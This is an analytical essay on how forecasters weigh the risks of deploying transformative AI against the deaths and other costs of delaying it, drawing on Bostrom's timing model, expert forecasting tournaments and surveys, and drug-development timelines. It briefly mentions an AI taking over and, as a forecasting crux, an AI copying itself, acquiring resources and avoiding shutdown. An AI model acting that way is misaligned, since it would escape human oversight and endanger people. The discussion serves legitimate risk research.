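# How forecasters weigh the risks of delaying transformative AI against the risks of deploying it

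## The two sides of the comparison

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might cure most diseases and make the world far richer, but it might also kill everyone if its builders lose control of it or somebody misuses it. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want to slow or stop its development until people know how to make it safe. But a delay would also do harm. People would go on dying of illnesses that the technology might have cured, civilisation would stay exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the world would miss out on possible economic growth. Forecasters who weigh a delay have to estimate both sets of dangers, even if only roughly.

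In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes both developing superintelligence and delaying it as risky. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will do so later. He objects to the popular comparison of AI development with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. The heart disease analogy fits individuals, who will all eventually die, better than it fits the species, which has no known terminal illness and faces only a smaller and much less certain chance of disaster each year. Much of the disagreement about delay stems from that difference.

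### The terms

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI can pass in any of three ways:

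- It can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, for about what a human worker costs, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs (or more than half of all wages) in 2016.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is deliberately loose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted a term that would also cover a system with large gaps in its abilities, so long as it changed the world. This matters when people weigh risks against benefits, because a system can be dangerous without being able to cure disease. An AI that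 transformed the world through surveillance alone would meet Karnofsky's definition. People who argue that delay causes deaths tacitly assume an AI that is very good at medical research.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave two examples other than extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever on a ruined planet, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. The concept's boundaries are unclear, and Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several candidate definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether the thing lost is potential or expected value. A permanent ban on advanced AI might itself count as an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's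 potential depends on the technology.

Launch risk, which some writers call transition risk, is the probability that deploying transformative AI causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity faces it once, at deployment. Background risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, in each year without transformative AI. Some writers call it state risk because it comes from remaining in a vulnerable state, and it accumulates every year humanity does so.

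Background risk, the yearly probability of human extinction, is easy to confuse with the mortality rate, the yearly probability that an individual dies of ordinary causes. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Those deaths don't bring humanity closer to extinction, because more people are born than die. In 2025, according to Our World in Data, 63 million people died and 132 million were born. Over a century nearly everyone now alive will die, but with a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving. A year's delay can therefore include many deaths while adding little to the risk of extinction.

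### A ten-year example

Suppose that the launch risk of transformative AI is 10% today, and that ten more years of safety work would cut it to 5%. The rate of safety progress, meaning how fast launch risk falls while deployment waits, is then a little under 7% a year. Suppose also that background risk is 0.1% a year. These numbers are invented for illustration, unlike the death rate, which comes from data.

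If humanity launches transformative AI now, it has a 90% chance of surviving. If it waits ten years, it must first survive the background risk over that period, with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, and then the launch, with probability 0.95. Multiplying the two gives a 94% chance of survival, four percentage points higher than if it launches now.

If the launch happens today, an average person alive now again has a 90% chance of living to see it succeed. If it is delayed ten years, she must first survive ordinary mortality of 0.76% a year, which has a probability of 0.9924¹⁰, or about 0.93, and then the safer launch must succeed. Her overall chance is 88%, or about one point lower if background risk is also counted. Waiting is therefore worse for her, although the same forecasts favored waiting in the previous calculation.

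| Whose chances | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 90% | 94% |
| Average person alive today | 0.76% | 90% | 88% |
| Healthy adult in the early twenties, rich country | 0.07% | 90% | 94% |
| Someone old or seriously ill (illustrative) | 3% | 90% | 70% |

The conflict between humanity and the average person appears only within a band of launch risks. If the alternative is to launch in ten years at a 5% risk, the risk cutoff, meaning the highest launch risk today at which a given model still favours deployment, is about 6% for humanity and about 12% for the average person. At a launch risk of 10%, the calculation for humanity therefore favours waiting, while the one for the average person favours launching now. At 4% both favour launching now, and at 20% both favour waiting.

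The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay differs even more. If the launch risk starts at 10%, waiting ten years is worthwhile for humanity if it lowers the risk to 9%, but for the average person only if it lowers the risk below 3%.

The average death rate of 0.76% also hides large differences between age groups. It is a crude rate, the measure used in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024), which divides deaths by population without adjusting for age. Bostrom puts the mortality of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08% a year, around a tenth of the world average, and at that rate waiting is as good for them as it is for humanity. Immediate launch becomes the better choice for an individual only when their mortality rate exceeds about 0.54% a year. Deaths are concentrated among the old, and half the world's people are younger than their early thirties,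 so most people probably have a mortality rate below that threshold. An immediate launch would then maximise the expected number of people who reach a successful launch, even though most people would individually do better to wait.

### Whose chances should count

Choosing between the rows of the table is a matter of ethics. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who already exist or will exist regardless of the choice. On an impersonal view, the value of future people also counts, including those whose existence depends on the choice.

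On the impersonal view, delay matters very little compared with existential risk. Bostrom (2003) made this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, long before AI timelines were a policy question. He started from the enormous number of lives that a civilisation spread across the stars could support, and the number lost for every second that its spread is delayed. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades, so a small change in the chance of ever reaching that future matters far more than a change in the date. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, the four points gained in the example would justify a delay of about 40 million years, far more than the ten years required.

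Someone with a person-affecting view can't dismiss the delay like this. She has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they all die together, as Bostrom put it in the same paper. He noted that the balance depends on what success would do for people already alive. If none of them would live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, each would lose perhaps 40 years on average to extinction. That is a huge disaster, but he placed it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Speed becomes urgent on this view only if the technology might arrive in time to extend existing lives by a great deal. Bostrom's 2026 paper, a model of timing for people alive today, covers only the person-affecting side and leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

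A person-affecting view can be entirely selfless, so the two views don't correspond neatly to selfishness and altruism. For example, a doctor who wants to save as many living patients as possible may hold a person-affecting view.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation for the average person assumes that success ends ordinary death at once. New treatments would actually take time to reach everyone, but the assumption is partly harmless, because a lag of, say, five years after launch would reduce the person's chances under both options by about the same proportion and wouldn't change which option ranks higher.

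The answer depends on how much life success would add. Waiting gives the average person about 9.6 more years of ordinary life before the launch, while launching now raises her chance of reaching whatever comes afterwards by two percentage points. In expected years of life, launching immediately is better only if success adds about 490 years (or 340, with background risk counted). If success added 60 years, waiting would be clearly better. The person-affecting case for speed in this example therefore requires radical life extension, which is far more than better hospitals could provide.

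The example also assumes that failure kills everyone. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, even if a superintelligence with the wrong goals took over. If such a system ruled the world but left most people alive, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe that the average person might survive. The launch risk would then be lower in the average person's calculation than in humanity's, so the two calculations would differ even more.

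Other simplifications bias the comparison in different directions. People alive today will grow older during the wait, with no newborns joining the group to lower its average age, so their death rate should climb above 0.76%, making waiting look worse for them. Medical progress without transformative AI would make waiting look better. The table also omits lost growth. Including it would favour an earlier launch, by an amount that depends on how much people value extra income once they are already rich. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch day, since better and better systems could spread gradually through the economy, but he expects the basic trade-off to remain.

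### Never, later, or built and held back

People arguing about whether to slow AI often conflate three decisions: whether to build transformative AI, when to build it, and how long to wait before deploying a finished system.

From the standpoint of people alive today, the easiest question is whether to build transformative AI at all. If nobody ever builds it, the average person's chance of seeing a successful launch is zero, so by that measure almost any launch risk is acceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is a fair reply to someone who wants a permanent ban, but it has little force against someone who wants a ten-year delay, because most people alive today would live to see the later and perhaps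 safer launch.

In practice, it can be hard to distinguish delaying superintelligence from never building it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. An 80-year delay is the same as never for a 70-year-old, but it makes little difference to humanity on the impersonal view. Bostrom also lists the danger that a pause its supporters meant to be short could become a permanent ban, so anyone weighing a pause has to include some probability that it doesn't end.

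The question of when to build transformative AI concerns the pace of research. Governments and companies influence that pace through funding, limits on chips and data centres, and sometimes policies they adopt for unrelated reasons. Bostrom doubts that anyone can shift the date much, because the technical problems are hard and developers compete fiercely.

Holding back a finished system is a narrower decision, which a handful of company leaders or officials might make. They could test the system itself, while safety researchers working years earlier have only its weaker predecessors. The ten-year delay in the example above could come before or after the system is built. The count of ordinary deaths is the same either way, since someone who dies of cancer in the sixth year dies in both cases. But the timing could matter for the fall in launch risk from 10% to 5%, because ten years before the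 system exists and ten years after could improve safety by very different amounts.

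## What expert forecasts of existential risk count and leave out

The ten-year example used invented figures of 10% for the launch risk and 0.1% a year for the background risk. Hundreds of experts have published estimates of the danger from AI and from other sources, but most of those estimates can't directly replace the invented figures. They give the chance of a disaster by some date, averaged over every course the century might take, including the ones where nobody builds transformative AI.

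### How the 2022 tournament worked

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers summarised the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general.

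The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the wording of the nuclear extinction question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI question had the same form. A second set of questions covered catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Despite the tournament's name, neither definition matches existential catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left eight billion people alive, both questions would resolve as "no".

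Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams, debated, and wrote up the best case for the team's median forecast and the cases for higher and lower ones. They could revise their own forecasts as they went. The organisers gave prizes for good arguments. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, and a prize for correctly forecasting survival could not be paid until 2100. So on long-range questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

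| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The first two rows are easy to mix up. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, mixed them up when he recalled 6% and 1% as the AI figures in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He also said there that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true risks could be higher or lower.

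The experts' forecasts may depend on how the question was asked and who answered it. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples they showed. People who work with probabilities are presumably less suggestible, but nobody ran the same test on the experts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists have worried about extinction from AI for longer than most people. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out.

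Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle whom to believe either. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of every kind of disaster. This is only limited support for the low numbers, because superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, which may be because they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

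### Why subtracting the AI figure doesn't work

The teams argued about AI mainly in terms of whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it could and would kill nearly everyone, how suddenly it would appear, whether its goals would go wrong, and whether people would hand it control of vital systems. All of these questions concern harm. One team said that AI might make a nuclear first strike more or less likely, and that it might make countermeasures to biological weapons easier to develop, but they didn't quantify either effect. Participants in the nuclear discussions listed the influence of transformative AI as an uncertainty. On pandemics, Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that most forecasters expected technology in general to provide more ways of fighting disease.

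A forecaster who thought AI would end the threat of pandemics could have lowered her estimate of the total risk of extinction, but readers couldn't tell this from the median. These forecasts include the harm of not building AI only in this way. They leave out deaths from cancer and old age, as well as lost economic growth, because these don't threaten the species.

It would be convenient if the total minus the AI figure gave the risk of a world without AI. Take a forecaster who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does. Her AI figure is 4%. Say her total is 5%. The remaining 1% is an average of the other dangers in both kinds of world:

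remaining risk = 0.8 × (other risks with AI) + 0.2 × (other risks without AI)

Very different beliefs are consistent with that 1%, as these invented cases show (for simplicity they treat the causes as mutually exclusive).

| AI's effect on other dangers | Other risks with AI | Other risks without AI | Total minus AI figure | Extinction risk that AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces them | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 2.5 points |
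| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5 points |
| Increases them | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 6 points |

All three forecasters would publish the same two numbers, 5% and 4%, yet the first thinks a century without AI is 15 times as dangerous as the third does. The problem gets worse the more likely a forecaster thinks AI is to arrive. If she is 99% sure that it will, we can learn almost nothing about a world without AI from her estimate of "other risks".

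The categories also overlap. If an AI designs a virus that kills everyone, the extinction counts under both AI and engineered pathogens. Williams suggests that some experts who gave high estimates for pathogens may have been thinking of an AI releasing one. If so, subtracting the AI figure from the total would leave some AI risk in a remainder that is meant to exclude it.

The published numbers are medians, which don't add up the way one person's probabilities should. Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI from their 1% for total risk leaves 0.62%, but their medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%. The experts' 6% for total risk comes from specialists in every field, while their 3% for AI comes from AI specialists alone, so subtracting one from the other mixes two groups.

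After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, conditional on AGI arising by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 1% and the median AI expert 6%. The question didn't specify a cause, so read literally it covers extinction from anything. The tournament's totals for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%. Each total should be a weighted average of the risk with AGI by 2070 and the risk without it, so taken at face value, the matching figures imply that extinction is equally likely whether or not AGI arises by 2070.

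Few participants can have meant that. Most probably understood the question as asking about extinction by AI, which is how the institute tabulated the answers. Only 23 AI experts answered it, and they weren't the same group as the experts behind the 6% total. This is about as close as the tournament came to comparing the two worlds, but the result is a coincidence and not a sound basis for conclusions.

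Williams notes as a limitation that participants had to give all-things-considered estimates, and so had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Some teams argued that AI risk was low because regulation would keep AI under control. A politician who cites their low estimate as a reason not to regulate has the argument backwards, since the forecasters had already assumed regulation. Likewise, if a forecaster expects governments to pause AI when it starts to look dangerous, her estimate already includes the safety gained from the pause.

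### Two camps and a thousand years

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much after the tournament as before it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

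The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only on AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by members of the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting, and arguing online and on video calls, while the median worried participant spent 31.

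The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their lower estimates therefore depend on people responding to the risk.

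The researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

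The two camps were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. This meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or human wellbeing falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. That is a much broader category than existential catastrophe, so the 30% can't be compared directly with the 0.12%. But timing accounts for a good part of the difference. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

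This makes it hard to infer a launch risk from the sceptics' answers. They thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform humans across nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If deploying such a system counts as the launch, their launch risk for this century is about 0.13%, and waiting would be the wrong choice under any model in which delay does much harm. If the launch comes only when AI has as much power over people as people have over other species, most of them placed it centuries later, and their risk might be a hundred times as high. Someone with that view can think the eventual danger is grave and still see no point in a ten-year pause now.

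This study defined existential catastrophe more broadly than the tournament did. It included both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. World output today is around a hundred times the $1 trillion threshold. A civilisation that never built advanced AI and stayed at its present income for a million years would therefore count as having avoided existential catastrophe, although by the previous section's definition it might well have lost most of its potential.

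### What AI researchers think

Participants in these exercises spent weeks on their forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but take each respondent much less time. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was about 5%. AlexChalk (2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*) quotes this figure in a forum post asking for newer survey results. Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

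Unlike the tournament's organisers, Grace and colleagues also asked about very good outcomes. About 68% of respondents thought good results from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. So most respondents, whether optimists or pessimists, saw a meaningful chance of the opposite extreme.

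But even these respondents were only estimating the chances of different outcomes of having superhuman AI. Deciding whether to build it also requires knowing what happens if we don't, which their answers don't cover. Grace and colleagues came closer when they asked whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. Respondents disagreed, which is some evidence against the idea that the field agrees on slowing down or on speeding up. But they gave only their preferences, not their reasons. One researcher may want slower progress because of misinformation or unemployment, and another may want faster progress because of cancer, without either having a view about extinction.

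The survey also suggests that wording can change these forecasts considerably. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. The same respondents' estimates of extinction risk deserve at least as much caution.

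### The 2025 and 2026 panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions come in two versions, one for slow and one for rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

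In May and June 2026 the panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% in the rapid scenario.

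The institute's summary doesn't give the matching any-cause figure for slow progress, but it does give the share of all catastrophic risk that the median expert attributes to AI: about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Dividing 2% by 30% gives a total of roughly 7% for slow progress. (The same calculation for rapid progress gives 15%, which matches the published number.)

| Median expert, catastrophe by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
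|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 10% |
| From any cause | about 7% (derived) | 15% |
| From everything except AI | about 5% (derived) | 5% (derived) |

In these forecasts, rapid AI progress roughly doubles the total danger and leaves the other dangers unchanged. If the experts expected AI to protect the world from pandemics and nuclear war, the bottom row should fall from left to right, and it doesn't. This evidence is rough because it rests on ratios of medians, and some panellists thought AI was so entangled with every other danger that the categories hardly made sense. The forecasts also concern the loss of a tenth of humanity, which the species would very probably survive. But they are the best indication so far of how experts think AI affects other dangers, and they give little support to the hope that faster progress would make the world safer from them.

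A month later the panel forecast benefits under the same two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. That gain is large by ordinary standards but tiny next to the 490 extra years of life that success had to offer the average person in the ten-year example before an immediate launch made sense. An expert could reply that "rapid progress by 2030" is a much weaker condition than a superintelligence that works as hoped. The panel considered risks and benefits in separate waves and never had to weigh one against the other.

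Even careful readers can misunderstand this kind of survey. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an early post on the panel's results, after readers noticed that it had misreported the chances of the scenarios. The question was about how panellists would later judge events, which isn't quite the same as the probability of the events.

### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three other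 AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%.

The data don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which covered topics including renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with estimates of long-run risk.

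The misses do undermine the superforecasters' timing. Those who took the later survey had put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.225%, or 1% assuming AGI by 2070. Someone who held both views could have thought AGI by 2070 no more than about 23% likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median date if it happens. This definition of AGI is looser because it leaves out physical work. Even so, a superforecaster who kept her 2022 view of how dangerous AGI would be, and changed only her view of when it arrives, should now put the chance of extinction by AI closer to 1% than to 0.225%.

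Forecasters haven't always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks of AI research and development was mostly right that year. On harder problems, the later forecast predicts faster progress. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, though counting substantial help makes this an easier test.

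If forecasters misjudge the date of a breakthrough, the error mostly affects their forecasts of when the launch will come. It matters less for their forecasts of whether the launch will go badly. Faster progress might leave less time for safety work, which would raise the risk of the launch, but each year in which more capable systems cause no disaster is some evidence that the risk is lower.

Some of the most alarming statements come from individuals. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly warned of an AI takeover. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress is rapid. The warning and the forecast aren't strictly comparable, because an AI could take over without killing anyone. Christiano has thought about the problem for far longer than most survey respondents,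 which is a reason to give his view some weight. It is also relevant that the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how many others agreed with them.

Like the survey respondents, Christiano is describing the danger of the world's current path. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know how much a delay would help.

### The two questions to ask

A forecaster who wanted to inform a decision about delay would need to answer a pair of questions:

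- If developers deploy transformative AI as soon as they can build it, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause by 2200?
- If governments hold back its deployment for ten years beyond that point, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause by 2200?

The difference between the two answers is the net effect of the delay on humanity's chances. The phrase "from any cause" matters because it includes the dangers that AI might reduce, and because it means forecasters don't have to decide whether an AI-designed virus counts as an AI risk. The forecast period has to extend past the postponed launch. If it ended in 2050, a pause until 2051 would appear to make the world safer just because the danger from AI would fall after the cutoff. A third version of the question, in which nobody ever builds transformative AI, would give the background risk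 directly.

Forecasters would also have to treat the delay as something governments impose, not as evidence about what sort of world they are in. For example, progress might be slow by 2030 because of a war over Taiwan, which would make the world more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing the panel's slow and rapid scenarios doesn't remove this problem.

None of the exercises described above included both questions. The survey after the 2022 tournament included a question similar to the first, but it was conditional on AGI by 2070 and had no counterpart for a world without AGI. The 2026 panel came closer by estimating the risk of catastrophe from any cause under two speeds of AI progress. However, its estimates were for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and they depended on how fast AI happens to advance rather than on a deliberate delay. In writing up the tournament's biological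 forecasts, Williams suggested that future participants should estimate risk under different policies. For AI, a ten-year delay would be an obvious policy to start with.

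## What a year of delay costs in disease and death

About 62 million people die of ordinary causes each year that governments or companies delay transformative AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2023), in *The Costs of Caution*, gives a slightly lower figure, 150,000 a day, and argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. A year of delay would cause some 60 million deaths only if a successful launch eventually brought deaths down to zero and medicine made no progress without transformative AI in the meantime.

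### Two curves a year apart

After a successful launch, deaths would start at 62 million a year and fall as new treatments reached patients. Launching a year later would delay the whole decline by a year, and the number of extra deaths would be the difference in total deaths between the two cases.

Suppose deaths would otherwise stay at 62 million a year, but after transformative AI launches they fall by 1.55 million each year for 20 years, to 31 million. (The economist Charles Jones also considers a halved mortality rate in his growth models.) If the launch comes a year late, annual deaths are 1.55 million higher in each of those 20 years. That adds up to 31 million additional deaths, of which only 1.55 million occur in the first year.

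If the fall took 40 years, the yearly excess would be half as large but last twice as long, so the total would still be 31 million. A lag before the first cures doesn't change the total either, because it moves both curves by the same amount. Slow clinical trials are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that delay would do little harm. They mean that fewer people alive today would survive to benefit, but a year's delay still pushes every later cure back by a year.

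The speed of the fall starts to matter once ordinary medicine is improving too. Researchers keep working during the delay, so a later launch starts from a better position. If AI would make medical progress ten times faster, the year of ordinary research during the delay saves the AI a tenth of a year's work, and the cures arrive nine-tenths of a year late. As a rough formula:

extra deaths ≈ eventual fall in yearly deaths × (1 − speed without AI ÷ speed with AI)

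Assuming the same halving of deaths, each year of delay would mean about 28 million lives lost if the speed-up is tenfold, and about 16 million if it is twofold.

These are deaths that treatment would have postponed, and the count is the same whether each person would have gained a month or fifty years. If the 31 million people in the first example would each have gained ten years, the loss is 310 million years of life, or about two weeks for every person alive. If they would each have gained 70 years, the loss is more than three months per person alive. Delay causes this loss only if the launch would have gone well, so a forecaster should multiply the loss by the chance of success.

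### From an idea to a patient

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known case for a very fast fall in disease and death. Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period would begin only once there is an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies.

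His argument is mostly about discovery. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major advance a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these advances, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Many of the advances could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Piper similarly argues that AI could replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones, so anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI.

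Laboratory work is harder to speed up because cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Amodei accepts these limits, so he predicts a century of progress in a decade and doubts that it could happen in a year.

AI is already useful at the start of this stage. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 small proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets in laboratory tests, with at least one success for each of five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. When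 the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody-like proteins, a much easier task, 70% of the new versions bound.

An 11% success rate is good enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs at once. Raising it to 100% would save money and perhaps some weeks. But a protein that binds its target may still be toxic, break down in the blood, or do nothing for the disease, and researchers learn much of this only by testing it in people.

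Clinical trials take up most of the time between research and approval. An OpenAI policy paper on AI in medicine gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and 12 to 15 years for the whole process. *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (Axios, 2026) mentions an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%. A 20% cut would still leave over six and a half years.

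Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and distinguishing a benefit that small from chance takes a huge study. If AI designed drugs with large effects, he expects trials could take about a year. Statistically, he is right up to a point, since testing a drug with three times the effect takes roughly a ninth as many patients.

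Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which has an unusually good rat model. Its phase 3 trials (the large final ones) succeed 83.7% of the time, against an average of 57.8%. Better candidates have not been enough to sustain development, though. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, before enough of them break a bone to show whether a drug works.

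This looks like a strong reply to the claim that trials will take a year, but a weaker one to the compressed century, since many trials can run at the same time. Long trials slow overall progress when one has to inform the next or when their cost deters investors. Teslo argues that both happen, since AI needs data from people to design better drugs for them, and companies avoid diseases in which results take years to appear. Ageing is the extreme case, because proving that a drug extends healthy life could mean following patients for decades. Yet the person-affecting case for speed in the ten-year example depended on radical life extension. Amodei also sees the problem, and guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers see early whether a treatment works.

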